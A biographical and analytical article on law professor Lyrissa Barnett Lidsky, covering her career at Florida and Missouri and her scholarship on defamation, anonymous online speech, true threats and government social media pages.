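# Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky: career and work on defamation, anonymous speech and social media

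## Education, appointments and honors

Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky is an American legal scholar who works on defamation and freedom of speech. She is a Distinguished Professor of Law at the University of Florida's Levin College of Law, where she holds the Raymond & Miriam Ehrlich Eminent Scholar Chair in U.S. Constitutional Law. From 2017 to 2022 she was dean of the University of Missouri School of Law. According to her UF Law faculty page, her research and teaching center on the intersection of tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, and the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press against government. She is the current author of *Sack on Defamation*, a two-volume treatise, and one of two scholars drafting a new Restatement of defamation law, an organized statement of judge-made law that the American Law Institute issues to guide courts.

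### Defamation law in brief

Defamation is a tort, so the injured person sues for money. Lawyers traditionally call it libel when written and slander when spoken. A plaintiff must generally show that the defendant told at least one third person a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, of a kind that harms reputation. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant was at fault, and either prove harm or show that the case falls in a category where the law presumes it.

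The degree of fault a defamation plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over errors in a civil rights advertisement that did not name him. The Supreme Court threw out the award and held that a public official must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Despite its name, actual malice does not mean spite. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures. Private plaintiffs can often win by proving negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

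Since 1996, a federal statute known as Section 230 has barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. A person libeled in a letter to the editor can sue both the newspaper and the letter's writer. If the same letter is posted on a website, the writer is usually the only available defendant, and may be anonymous.

### From Texas to the Florida faculty

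Lidsky graduated summa cum laude from Texas A&M University in 1989 with a degree in English and political science. Justia's *Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky*, a lawyer directory entry, lists a perfect grade average and the President's Endowed Scholarship, which it describes as the university's highest award for academic achievement. She then studied medieval legal history and the early growth of the common law, the law that judges build up case by case, at Cambridge University on a Fulbright scholarship. The subject relates to her later work because defamation is still mostly common law, with a layer of constitutional rules that the Supreme Court has added since 1964.

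Lidsky entered the University of Texas School of Law in 1990. David A. Anderson, who taught her there, remembered "a small-town girl with a strong West Texas accent" who was bright and industrious and left with a sophisticated legal mind. The school published his recollection when she became a dean. By then he had co-authored three editions of a casebook with her, so he was not a neutral source, but her grades support his assessment. She graduated in 1993 with high honors, which Justia equates with the top 3% of the class, and joined the Order of the Coif, an honor society for leading law graduates. Justia also lists a full academic scholarship and prizes in professional responsibility and labor law.

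She was also articles editor of the *Texas Law Review*. Students run most American law reviews, choosing and editing the work of established scholars. Lidsky's own student piece, "Intrusion and the Investigative Reporter", appeared in the *Review* in 1992. It already dealt with the friction between tort law and the work of the press, in this case over the privacy tort of intrusion.

After law school, Lidsky clerked in San Francisco for Judge Joseph T. Sneed of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Such clerkships, in which recent graduates spend a short period helping a judge research cases and draft opinions, are a common route into law teaching.

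Lidsky joined the Florida faculty in 1994, according to the University of Missouri's *MU Provost Announces New School of Law Dean* (2017) and later notices from Florida. The Associated Press (2017) gave the year as 1984, which cannot be right because she did not finish college until 1989. The date is most likely a typo.

Her first publications as a teacher covered a wider range of subjects than her later ones. A 1994 article dealt with what employees may say at work after a strike, and a 1995 article with the legal philosopher Robert Summers. By 1998 she had returned to writing about the press, with a long article on intrusive reporting and how the law should respond to it. Her first article on lawsuits against anonymous online critics followed in 2000. She taught torts, constitutional law, media law, internet law, professional responsibility and an introduction to lawyering. Anderson brought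 her in as co-author of *Mass Media Law*, a casebook (a textbook built from edited court opinions) whose seventh, eighth and ninth editions carry her name. He said that by 2017 more of the book was her work than his.

At Florida, Lidsky held the Stephen C. O'Connell Chair in Law. Justia lists that title for the whole period from 1994 to July 2017, but this probably includes years when she held earlier ranks, because law schools rarely hire a beginner into a named chair. She also served as associate dean for faculty development, for international programs (from August 2013 to July 2016, according to Justia), and finally for graduate and non-J.D. programs, which cover everything outside the standard American law degree. According to the University of Missouri's announcement, in that last post she recruited students from around the world and started and managed partnerships at home and abroad.

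Biographies give different totals for Lidsky's years at Florida, mostly because they count them differently. Her first period there, from 1994 to the end of June 2017, lasted about twenty-three years, the figure in the University of Texas School of Law's *Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky*. The American Law Institute gives "over 23 years". The University of Texas School of Law's class note, *Lyrissa Lidsky*, and an entry of the same title in an online directory of law deans both give 22, which fits if only completed years are counted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Lyrissa Lidsky* gives 25, presumably including the first two years after her return, since it mentions a 2024 article as recent. The faculty page's "over 25 years" must also include the second period.

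### Dean at Missouri

The deanship at Missouri's law school came open on May 27, 2016, when Gary Myers, who had held it since 2012, announced that he would step down in August. Two days earlier, Kevin Elmer, a former Republican state representative, had sued Myers and the university over a public records request. Elmer alleged that Myers had conspired with Josh Hawley, an associate professor then running for state attorney general, to keep Hawley's school emails private, KBIA reported in *MU School of Law Dean Resigns* (2016). A university spokesman said the suit had played no part in the resignation, which Myers had been discussing with the provost for months. Myers stayed on as a professor. Kenneth Dean, the senior associate provost, took over as interim dean, a role he had filled three times, according to The Maneater, the student newspaper.

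The search committee interviewed four finalists. Bob Bailey, an assistant dean emeritus who served on the committee, said in KBIA's *New MU Law School Dean Announced* that Lidsky stood out for her commitment to teaching and for wanting to be a "very hands-on" dean, both inside and outside the school. The provost, Garnett Stokes, announced the choice on April 3, 2017, and Lidsky began on July 1 as the school's 17th dean. The Maneater and the University of Texas School of Law both reported that she was the first woman to hold the post at the school, which dates from 1872. She also became the Judge C.A. Leedy Professor of Law.

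The school was small, with about 320 students and 37 full-time faculty. The university agreed to pay her $330,000 a year, according to the Associated Press. The dean was responsible for strategy, budgets, hiring faculty and staff, and fundraising.

Fundraising is the best documented of these. In July 2019 Charles R. Wall, an alumnus, announced that the Wall Family Foundation "will be asked to give" the law school $4.5 million, according to the University of Missouri's *Mizzou celebrates record-breaking year in giving* (2019). The foundation had not yet given the money. Of the total, $2 million was for scholarships and $2.5 million was for two professorships, an existing chair in corporate law and governance and a new one in constitutional law once the school had found a candidate. Lidsky said the gift would let students choose careers "without the burden of indebtedness." The announcement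 came near the end of a university-wide campaign that had raised more than $1.2 billion, so the university's fundraisers share the credit with the dean.

The school's Innocence Clinic, where students investigate possible wrongful convictions under a professor's supervision, restarted during Lidsky's deanship with the help of a $500,000 grant from the US Department of Justice's research arm. The money would pay for DNA tests in cases where eyewitnesses might have picked out the wrong person. The Southeast Missourian's *$500K federal grant to help restart MU Innocence Clinic* reported that eight students would work there in spring 2020, on cases from the Midwest Innocence Project.

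The Family Violence Clinic also closed, in November 2020, according to Arena's *MU School of Law will reopen its Family Violence Clinic* (2023). Since 1993 it had represented low-income victims of abuse, helping them obtain protective orders and sometimes with adoptions. Missourinet's *MU's Family Violence Clinic slated for January 2024 reopening* (2023) attributes the closure to a retirement combined with a pandemic hiring freeze. A dean would not ordinarily control either, but the school did not reopen the clinic until April 2024, under Lidsky's successor and with $400,000 of state money, according to the National Jurist's *Mizzou Law reopens Child and Family Justice Clinic*.

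The pandemic also affected the graduating class of 2020. That July, *Clerk of Court's statement regarding July bar examination* (AuBuchon, 2020) confirmed that Missouri would hold its bar exam on the scheduled dates, with masks, distancing and extra venues. Graduates could postpone without a fee under an April order from the state's Supreme Court. The court made these decisions, not the law school. The main evidence of Lidsky's own part in that year is a letter she wrote to the school after the killing of George Floyd.

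In the letter, Lidsky (2020) accepted an invitation from the president of the school's Black Law Students Association to join its members as an ally, and urged everyone else to do the same. She wrote that a long history of racism still showed in the failures of the justice system, and that lawyers had a duty to work for legal reform as well as to condemn the killings. Much of the letter is about the school. Before the campus emptied that spring, she and two colleagues had begun talking with students about the school's culture for students of color, LGBTQ students and older or otherwise non-traditional students. She planned to appoint an advisory group on equal justice within the week. The letter is good evidence of her priorities but weaker evidence of results, because it describes the group only as a plan.

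Seven months later she signed the *Law Deans Joint Statement on the 2020 Election* (Ouellette, Dinerstein and more than a hundred other law deans, 2021). The deans called the January 6 attack on the US Capitol an assault on democracy and the rule of law. They also criticized fellow lawyers who had challenged the election's outcome without supporting their claims with facts or evidence. They prefaced the statement by saying that they did not use their positions to advance individual views and rarely spoke together.

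Lidsky stepped down as dean at the start of July 2022, after five years. (The Missouri Bar's *Changes and traditions at Missouri law schools* (2022) gives the date as July 4; the directory of deans gives July 5.) Paul Litton, who had been associate dean for research and faculty development, became interim dean and later dean. According to the Missouri Bar article, the class of 2021 had an employment rate of 97.6%, twelfth in the country, and 93% of the class of 2022 passed the Missouri bar exam, the second-highest rate among the state's four law schools. Both classes did all or nearly all of their studies while Lidsky was dean, but the figures cannot show how much she contributed, because they also depend on the job market, the faculty and the students.

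While at Missouri, she published an article on online threats with Linda Riedemann Norbut in the *California Law Review* in 2018. The first preliminary draft of the defamation Restatement dates from 2021. She was already well into that project when she left Missouri, and it took up much of her time afterwards.

### The return to Florida

Lidsky rejoined the Florida faculty in August 2022 as "a Raymond & Miriam Ehrlich Chair in U.S. Constitutional Law", according to a notice carried by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS). Florida announced a second Ehrlich chair for the same month, which went to Tracey Maclin, a specialist in constitutional criminal procedure, according to another AALS notice.

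A named chair is a professorship supported by a donor's gift, which the university invests, using the income to help pay for the holder's salary or research. The gift gives the donor, or someone the donor wishes to honor, lasting recognition in the chair's name, and it helps the school attract people it might otherwise lose to competitors. The University of Florida (2026) announced a $1 million gift from Hugh F. Culverhouse Jr., an alumnus, to set up another chair in constitutional law at the same school, with recruitment as a stated purpose. The Ehrlich chair brought Lidsky back to the faculty just after she had spent five years running another law school.

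Lidsky was promoted to Distinguished Professor in 2026. Her current profile lists this title beside the one that came with her move in 2022, but the two are separate. UF Law announced her promotion together with those of four colleagues, in recognition of their teaching, research and service.

### Honors

Lidsky received most of her teaching awards during her first period at Florida. Students there chose her twice as Teacher of the Year and three times as faculty speaker at graduation, and a faculty committee also named her Teacher of the Year once. These counts come from her profile at the University of Texas School of Law, which lists her on its board of advisors.

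Missouri Lawyers Media, a legal news publisher, named her its 2020 Woman of the Year. The University of Texas profile attributes the award to her scholarship, passion for law, mentorship of students and engagement with the law school's supporters, while the Florida faculty page lists institutional leadership first. By both accounts, the award was partly for her work as dean. It came in the same year as the pandemic and the letter on racial justice.

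The American Law Institute (ALI) appointed Lidsky as a Reporter, a scholar who drafts a Restatement, for the volume on defamation and privacy. The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* names Robert Post of Yale Law School as her fellow Reporter. She had written about Post's work in 2020, when she contributed an essay on his article "The Social Foundations of Defamation Law" to a journal symposium on articles that matter.

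Lidsky's most recent prize is the 2025 Harry W. Stonecipher Award for research on media law and policy, which she shared with Christina Koningisor, a former lawyer for the *New York Times* who teaches in San Francisco. The award came from outside the legal academy. The Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication gives it through its law and policy division. They won for "First Amendment Disequilibrium", a 2024 *Virginia Law Review* article on the balance of power between the press and the government. The publication list on Lidsky's faculty page omits Koningisor's name, but UC Law San Francisco's *Prof. Christina Koningisor Wins National Award for Press Freedom Scholarship* confirms that they wrote the article together.

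## Lawsuits against anonymous online critics

In the late 1990s, people who traded stocks from home discussed companies on internet message boards such as Yahoo! Finance, usually under invented names. Some of the companies sued them for libel. A company that did not know who had written a post would sue "John Doe", then subpoena the poster's internet provider for the real name. Lidsky wrote about these suits in *Silencing John Doe* (*Duke Law Journal*, 2000). She listed about two dozen of them, many so new that no court had published a decision.

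### Why companies sued people who could not pay

The typical John Doe had neither savings nor insurance to pay a libel award. Plaintiffs sued anyway partly because Section 230 protected the internet services from liability for users' posts, but most people with a tort claim drop it if the other side has no money. Libel suits also usually failed. In the research Lidsky cited, only 13% of libel plaintiffs eventually won, and only 5% of corporations that counted as public figures did.

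Lidsky concluded that the companies sued mostly for reasons other than damages. By announcing a suit in a press release, a company could reassure shareholders that damaging rumors were false. It could also find out whether the critic was an employee. Suing could silence the critic, since people often went quiet once they lost their anonymity, and it might discourage others.

One of her examples was Hitsgalore.com, which had a search engine for businesses. It reported revenue of less than $10,000 for 1998. After it became publicly traded in early 1999, its market value rose from $53 million to $1 billion in less than three months. On May 11, Bloomberg News reported that one of its founders had been in trouble with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over false promises to customers of an earlier internet firm. The share price, which had peaked at $20.69, ended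 the week at $7.09.

Posters on two message boards called Hitsgalore.com a scam and its officers crooks. One of them, "Mr. Pink", dared the company to sue. It then filed a $20 million claim against one named person, four screen names and a long list of John Does. It took almost a year to sue Bloomberg, although the Bloomberg report had come just before the price collapsed. Lidsky found the timing suspicious, because a company in that position could appear to be fighting back, and draw attention away from the bad news, simply by filing a complaint. The case against the posters had been dismissed by June 2000.

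### The effect on other speakers

Even a weak libel claim can do a lot of damage, because defending against it costs money. Lidsky's example was not strictly a John Doe suit, since the defendant had signed his name. He had rented a U-Haul truck to move from Florida to Georgia, and it broke down so often that an eight-hour trip took twenty-seven. When his complaints got nowhere, he set up "The U-Hell Website" and invited other customers to add their stories. U-Haul sued him and his roommate for libel and trademark infringement in Arizona, where the company is based, and the two could not afford to go there. Two civil liberties groups represented them for free and the Arizona suit was dismissed, but most people in their position would not have found a lawyer.

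The larger worry was that people who heard of such suits would say nothing, even when they had something true to say, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Lidsky acknowledged in *Anonymity in Cyberspace* (2009) that the extent of this effect could not be measured. She accepted that some posters had too little money to fear a libel suit, but thought that even people of modest means would dread being sued. They could also lose their jobs, as one defendant did.

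Lidsky compared the message boards to gossip, and found more idle speculation and off-topic trivia on them than serious financial discussion. She still thought they deserved strong protection, because large corporations affect how people live and work, and ordinary shareholders had few ways to discuss them in public before the internet. Executives also read the boards, which gave small investors a little influence in a market that big institutions dominated.

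### Why actual malice was not enough

The actual malice standard is meant to protect people who criticize the powerful, and it seems to fit these cases well. Lidsky argued that a publicly traded company should usually count as a public figure when the post appears on a message board about that company. The company would then have to prove that the poster had lied or been reckless about the truth.

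The Supreme Court developed the rule with newspapers in mind. A reporter has training, an editor, often a lawyer to consult, and professional reasons to get the facts right. The typical poster has none of these and may be repeating a rumor from someone else on the board, where people care more about speed than accuracy. A court could easily call that reckless. The rule might therefore protect an amateur less than a professional, though the amateur is less able to pay for a defense.

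It also tends to help too late, because courts often did not apply the constitutional protections until summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. By then the parties have usually spent heavily on collecting evidence, and a defendant who would have won may already have given up.

### Adapting the opinion privilege

Lidsky proposed that courts rely instead on the opinion privilege, which protects statements that readers would not take as assertions of provable fact. A judge can apply it on a motion to dismiss, near the start of a case.

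The difficulty was *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), in which a sports columnist had implied that a school coach lied under oath. The Supreme Court held that the coach could sue, focusing on whether the accusation could be checked and paying little attention to where it had appeared. Lower courts disagreed about how much context still mattered. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an author could sue over a *New York Times* review that accused him of "too much sloppy journalism". The same panel then reversed itself, admitting that it had given too little weight to the context of a book review.

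The Hitsgalore.com posters would risk liability if courts looked only at whether a statement could be checked, because it is possible to find out whether a company has defrauded its investors. Most of the posters had apparently made little effort to do so. Lidsky wanted courts to ask how the board's users would have understood the posts. Most posters claimed no firsthand knowledge and were obviously reacting to the Bloomberg story. Their posts were angry, badly spelled and full of insults (one used the term "flying turd"). The boards also carried warnings to be careful about relying on what was posted. Lidsky argued that a reader in that setting would take "100% SCAM" as an expression of outrage, not a report of a crime.

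She found support in *Biospherics v. Forbes* (1998), where a federal appeals court rejected a claim for more than $15 million over a stock tip in *Forbes*, partly because of the column's breezy tone. The comparison is useful but inexact, because the *Forbes* column disclosed the facts it relied on, which were apparently true, while some of the posters went well beyond what Bloomberg had reported.

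The argument for considering context is that libel harms people by changing what others think of them, so a court cannot judge the harm without knowing how the audience understood the words. Lidsky gave the example of a protester outside an abortion clinic who calls a doctor a murderer. Taken literally, this accuses the doctor of a crime, but everyone who hears it knows that the protester is condemning abortion.

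Lidsky's account of the boards contains some tension. If readers discount the posts, companies have little reason to fear them, yet she also wrote that people traded on the information. Hitsgalore.com better fits the view that readers discount the posts. Some posters had apparently called the company a scam before the Bloomberg story, and she saw no sign that they had moved its stock price. But this is only one company, and a rumor about a less notorious one might do more damage.

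### Limits on the privilege

Lidsky did not think every plaintiff was a bully. A false post can reach far more people than ordinary gossip, and others can copy it faster than the victim can correct it. She also thought libel law could improve online discussion. People may stay away from a forum if they expect vicious personal attacks, and those who remain have trouble finding useful information among the lies. Some users of the financial boards even praised companies for suing other users.

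Her main example was *HealthSouth v. Krum*. A former employee of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation clinics, had attacked the company and its chief executive on Yahoo! Finance, and boasted in detail of an affair with the executive's wife. When HealthSouth and the couple sued, he lost his $35,000-a-year job. He settled by signing an apology, agreeing to pay $50 a month to charity for four years, and doing community service. The executive earned $13 million a year, so he was clearly not suing for the money. (The attacks on the company itself are a poor example of baseless criticism, because federal regulators charged HealthSouth with a huge accounting fraud in 2003.)

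The boasts about the affair are the hard case for Lidsky's approach. Readers probably did not believe them, which suggests they did little harm to anyone's reputation, but they were still humiliating. She therefore proposed limiting the privilege to matters of public concern, which would exclude the sex life of a private person. She also wanted judges to assess each statement separately and to withhold protection from posters who encouraged readers to trust them, for instance by claiming expertise or inside information.

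### The Hvide hearing

Even a generous opinion privilege would not help posters who lost their anonymity before a court had considered it. Lidsky admitted that her proposal did little to ease the fear of exposure itself. But a brief she had helped the American Civil Liberties Union draft in a Florida case, *Hvide v. John Does 1 through 8*, offered a partial solution, which was for the court to decide whether the posts were protected opinion before ordering anyone to identify the posters.

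Lidsky then represented one of the Does at a 2000 hearing in the case. She recalled in a footnote to her 2009 article that the judge compared anonymous internet speakers to hooded members of the Ku Klux Klan and admitted that she did not use the internet much. Lidsky gave this as an example of the hostility that early John Does faced when they tried to block a subpoena. The account comes from a lawyer for one side, though the footnote cites a court record.

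### How much proof before a court unmasks a speaker

Over the next nine years, courts developed unmasking tests, which set out what a plaintiff must show before learning a speaker's name. Lidsky and Thomas Cotter recommended their own standards in a 2007 article, "Authorship, Audiences, and Anonymous Speech".

Most of the tests begin with notice. The plaintiff has to try to tell the poster about the subpoena, if necessary by leaving a message on the same board, so that the poster has a chance to object. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has some substance. By 2009, Lidsky counted four main versions of this second requirement:

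| What the plaintiff must show | Example |
|---|---|
| A good-faith basis for the claim | *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum to America Online* (Virginia, 2000) |
| A complaint that would survive a motion to dismiss, meaning that the facts alleged would add up to a valid claim if they were true | *Lassa v. Rongstad* (Wisconsin, 2006) |
| Evidence for each element of the claim, after which the court weighs its strength against the right to speak anonymously | *Dendrite v. Doe* (New Jersey, 2001) and *Independent Newspapers v. Brodie* (Maryland, 2009) |
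| Enough evidence to survive summary judgment, with no separate weighing | *Doe v. Cahill* (Delaware, 2005) |

The biggest practical difference is between the second row and the third. Almost anyone can allege that a post is false, but from the third row on the plaintiff has to produce evidence. Courts make an exception for actual malice, because a plaintiff can hardly prove what an unknown person was thinking. Lidsky thought it fair to demand evidence on the other elements, since the plaintiff would eventually have to prove them anyway.

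Lidsky thought the test in *Dendrite* and *Brodie* was becoming dominant. In *Brodie*, a businessman sued over comments on a newspaper's website, and the trial judge ordered the newspaper to identify five commenters. Maryland's highest court reversed the order. The three commenters he had sued had written about someone else, and he had waited too long to sue the other two.

Lidsky doubted that the extra weighing step was necessary. She argued that a court already balances the interests when it demands evidence, because it protects the speaker's anonymity until the plaintiff shows that the claim is viable. Weighing the interests again can only help the speaker, and may defeat a good claim. The *Dendrite* test could therefore protect a speaker more than the *Cahill* test, even though the *Cahill* test's name sounds more demanding. She saw one possible use for the extra step, which was to let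 a poster who feared violence explain this to the judge in private.

### What the courts did with context

The clearest sign of Lidsky's influence is *Krinsky v. Doe 6*, a 2008 California appeals court decision. A company president had sued ten anonymous posters and subpoenaed Yahoo! for their names. One of them, Doe 6, had called her and other executives "boobs, losers and crooks" and referred to her "fake medical degree". The court refused to unmask him, reading the remarks as crude ridicule in an argument already under way on the message board, partly about whether her degree from a Caribbean school entitled her to call herself an M.D.

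The court observed that on message boards, "'venting' is at least as common as careful and considered argumentation." The whole sentence appears word for word in Lidsky's 2000 article. The court adopted her description of the boards and an approach to context very close to hers.

A federal judge in Connecticut was less receptive the same year. Anonymous posters on AutoAdmit, a message board for law students, had written degrading sexual comments about two women at Yale, including threats of rape. One poster argued that nobody could take the comments as fact because the board was notorious for meaningless abuse. The judge replied that someone who searched for the women's names could find the posts without knowing anything about the board.

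This is a serious problem for an approach based on the habits of regular users, because a search engine can bring in readers, including employers, who do not share those habits. Lidsky answered that the judge could have reached the same result by looking at the posts in context. Some of the posters claimed to know the women in real life, and some of the sexual allegations were arguably specific enough to be factual. The women also had not sought any public role, so the suit posed little threat to public debate. Her answer is consistent with the limits she had set in 2000, but it does not address readers who arrive from a search engine.

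### Why neither side was well protected

By 2009 the law protected anonymous speakers much better, but Lidsky was still dissatisfied. Protection varied by state, so a plaintiff with money could look for a favorable court. It also did little for speakers who could not afford a lawyer. Public interest groups had won many of the new protections, but they could represent only a few of the people who needed help.

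Victims of false attacks were not much better off. The two women at Yale found lawyers who worked for free, largely because of the publicity, and they identified several of their attackers before reaching a confidential settlement. They could not trace others, who had posted from public computers. Most private people would not have got that far. Many victims mainly want the posts removed, but Lidsky pointed out that libel law offered damages instead, which are useless against a defendant with no money. Some victims hired reputation management companies to push the posts down in search results, since a lawsuit could easily draw more attention to them.

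Lidsky asked the Supreme Court to set a single national standard for unmasking anonymous speakers. She thought the slow, state-by-state development of the law had been useful at first, because judges needed time to learn how people used message boards. But she saw a risk in waiting. Courts had written tests that protected anonymous speakers when the typical plaintiff was a powerful company, and she wondered whether they would have been as protective if the first cases had involved the bullying of private people.

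## Readers, government and the press

Lidsky's proposals for the message boards assumed that readers can tell an angry outburst from a factual accusation. She later examined where First Amendment law's assumptions about readers come from and whether they are true.

### The rational reader

In *Nobody's Fools*, Lidsky (2010) identified two assumptions the Supreme Court makes about the audience for "core speech", a loosely defined category that covers at least politics and may extend to history, science and the arts. The Court assumes that people can judge for themselves whether such speech is true and credible, and that more speech is generally better than less. The justices rarely state either assumption or look for evidence to support it.

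One of her examples was *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Cohen had worn a jacket reading "Fuck the Draft" in a courthouse corridor, and a state court upheld his thirty-day sentence because the jacket might have provoked someone to attack him. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that nobody there could reasonably have taken the words as a personal insult. Lidsky pointed out that the Court, like California, had little evidence for its prediction of how people would react. Nobody had reacted violently, but that may have been luck. She compared the justices, who had imagined a reasonable audience, to literary critics who interpret a novel through the eyes of an ideal, well-informed reader.

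Libel law uses the same imagined reader. In *Greenbelt v. Bresler* (1970), a real estate developer sued over newspaper articles that described his negotiating position with a city council as "blackmail". The Court held that even a careless reader would have recognized this as exaggeration. The opinion privilege depends on this kind of reasoning, which means speakers do not have to anticipate every possible misreading.

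Psychologists have given good reasons to doubt that people reason so well. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same choice was described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble. More information does not always help, either. Among shoppers who could sample six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those offered twenty-four. Derek Bambauer, another law professor, concluded from such research that courts should stop treating public debate as a marketplace in which the best ideas win, which would leave government more room to regulate it.

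Lidsky accepted the experiments but not the conclusion. She argued that mental shortcuts usually work, as when voters use a candidate's party to guess at policies they have not studied, and that individual errors tend to cancel out in large, diverse groups. The second point is weaker, as she admitted in a footnote, because biases can push everyone in the same direction.

Her better argument was that government officials have the same biases as everyone else, and also have an interest in silencing their critics. During the Red Scare that followed the Russian Revolution, state laws against radical speech led to more than 1,400 arrests. Southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, on the pretext that voters had to be intelligent enough to choose. Measuring how real audiences respond would not solve the problem, because it would make lawsuits slower and more expensive.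 Trademark courts already use consumer surveys, and one had to decide whether confusion among 7.6% of customers was enough to matter.

These are good reasons to distrust censors, but they do not show that audiences are rational, and Lidsky did not claim that they do. She called the rational audience a "flawed but worthy ideal" and hoped it would encourage citizens to live up to it, much as negligence law holds everyone to the standard of a reasonable person. Probably few people know the rational-audience standard exists. The ideal is also harder to defend in libel and threat cases, where a misreading may harm someone other than the reader.

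### Libel and threats on social media

Lidsky returned to libel in "Of Reasonable Readers and Unreasonable Speakers" (2016), written with the media law scholar RonNell Andersen Jones. The title refers to readers, who matter to the opinion privilege, and to speakers, whose knowledge determines whether there was actual malice. Lidsky and Jones wanted judges to interpret a post in light of the customs of the platform where it appeared.

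A lawsuit against the singer Courtney Love shows how the two doctrines interact. In 2010 Love tweeted that her former lawyer had been "bought off". A claim that someone took a bribe can be checked, so the tweet looks like an assertion of fact, though followers used to Love's outbursts might have discounted it. In 2014 a Los Angeles jury found for Love because the lawyer had not proved actual malice. Lidsky had worried in 2000 that this standard would protect amateurs less than professional reporters, but here it protected an amateur who apparently believed what she wrote.

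The main objection to this approach is that it can excuse too much. Ann Bartow, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss recent scholarship, found it engaging but objected that context should not be everything. Some courts have gone further than Lidsky would. Dreibelbis (2021) found that they treat social media posts as inherently exaggerated, while other courts do not, so the precedents conflict. Such a blanket rule ignores context, since people also use social media to report facts, and it contradicts Lidsky's earlier advice that judges assess each statement separately.

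Misreadings can have worse consequences in criminal law. The First Amendment does not protect "true threats", meaning serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence. In *#I🔫U*, Lidsky and Norbut argued that social media make threats more common but also make innocent remarks easier to misunderstand. Character limits leave little room for explanation, and a hashtag or emoji can change what a sentence means. They proposed a procedure that would let defendants raise the context of their words before trial.

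The prosecution of Justin Carter, a Texas teenager, illustrates the danger. In 2013 Carter made a remark about shooting children during an online argument over a video game. By his family's account, he immediately added that he was joking. A woman in Canada reported the remark, and prosecutors pursued a felony charge for five years before settling for a misdemeanor. *True Threats And American Cultural Gulfs*, an essay on the legal blog Popehat, used the case to show that the two sides had no shared idea of a "reasonable person". In its account, people who spent their lives online saw the remark as obvious nonsense, while the Texas officials found it terrifying.

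Judges who consider context must still decide whose understanding counts. Colorado's highest court tried to answer this question in *In Interest of R.D.* (2020), which concerned tweets that one student sent another during an argument after a local school shooting. The court told judges to consider all the circumstances and ask how an intended or foreseeable recipient would reasonably perceive the statement. It also suggested that experts could explain coded meanings and the customs of an online community. The decision came close to what Lidsky and Norbut wanted, but its test did not require proof that the speaker understood how the words would come across.

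The US Supreme Court added that requirement in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, who repeatedly blocked him. The Court held that the state had to prove he was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take his messages as threats of violence. The Court had left open whether recklessness was enough in *Elonis v. United States* (2015). *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Chicken* recounts that Justice Samuel Alito wanted to adopt that standard then.

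*Counterman* gives someone like Carter a defense that does not depend on which reader's interpretation the court adopts. Courts still need context to decide whether the words were a threat and what the speaker probably realized. But a jury often has to decide what a defendant was thinking, so a defendant could still spend years under a felony charge before winning. The ruling therefore does not replace the early hearing that Lidsky and Norbut proposed.

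The opposite worry is that the authorities do not take online threats seriously enough. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes how someone sent the journalist Amanda Hess seven tweets, claiming to have killed a woman before, to live in the same state as Hess and to be looking for her. When she called the police in Palm Springs, the officer asked what Twitter was, and the department did nothing more. Attention to context would have helped Hess, because the details in the tweets made the threat more credible. But an officer who thinks nobody means what they write online could easily use context as an excuse to do nothing.

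### Government pages and their critics

The reader also matters when the government provides a place to speak. A city may not silence a critic in a public park, but it does not have to print the critic's views in its own newsletter. Public forum doctrine distinguishes these situations by the kind of space the government controls.

| Kind of space | Example | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional public forum | A street or park | Very little control over what people say |
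| Designated public forum | A space the government has deliberately opened to public speech | Very little control while it stays open |
| Limited public forum | A meeting open for certain topics or groups | Set reasonable limits, but not exclude a viewpoint |
| Nonpublic forum | A school's internal mail system | Choose who has access, but not exclude a viewpoint |
| Government speech | A permanent monument in a park | Choose the message |

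A government Facebook page does not fit neatly into any row, because the posts are the government's own speech while the comments come from the public. In *Public Forum 2.0*, Lidsky (2011) imagined a mayor of Jonesville, Florida, whose staff set up a page about saving energy. When local party leaders argue in the comments about whether global warming is a hoax, the mayor has the argument removed, along with some profanity and anti-Semitic remarks. Lidsky found it hard to determine whether this was constitutional, though she thought it should be easy. Such uncertainty led Redondo Beach, California, to close its Facebook page in 2010, after its city attorney warned of the legal risks.

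Whether a page counted as a public forum depended largely on whether the government had intended to open one. A well-advised official could therefore keep control of the page by posting a disclaimer, and a less careful one might lose control by accident. Lidsky proposed that courts look instead at how people use the page. If it allows comments, courts should presume that the comment section is a public forum, whatever the official intended. An official who wanted full control would have to turn off comments.

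In return, officials could use automatic filters to remove profanity, and could delete abuse and defamation aimed at private citizens, but not attacks on officials. They would have to publish their rules and leave a visible tag wherever they removed a comment. Lidsky conceded that some officials would misuse this power against their critics, but she thought that without it many would never open a page to comments. In Jonesville, officials would probably have to leave up the argument about global warming. It is less clear whether they could delete an anti-Semitic comment that named nobody.

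That uncertainty is a serious weakness, because officials may not favor one viewpoint over another, even when they find a view hateful. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), a trademark case, the Supreme Court treated a ban on disparaging names as viewpoint discrimination. A ban on abusive comments could have the same problem, though a filter for swear words is safer. *The New-age Streets and Parks* goes further than Lidsky, arguing that government-run accounts should be treated like streets and parks because officials have used the weaker categories to censor people.

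Courts soon had to decide whether a social media page belonged to the government, a question the Jonesville example did not raise. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that President Trump had created a public forum in the replies to his Twitter account, a ruling the Supreme Court later vacated because he had left office. D'Antonio (2019) objected that courts in such cases had not asked when an individual official has the authority to create a forum.

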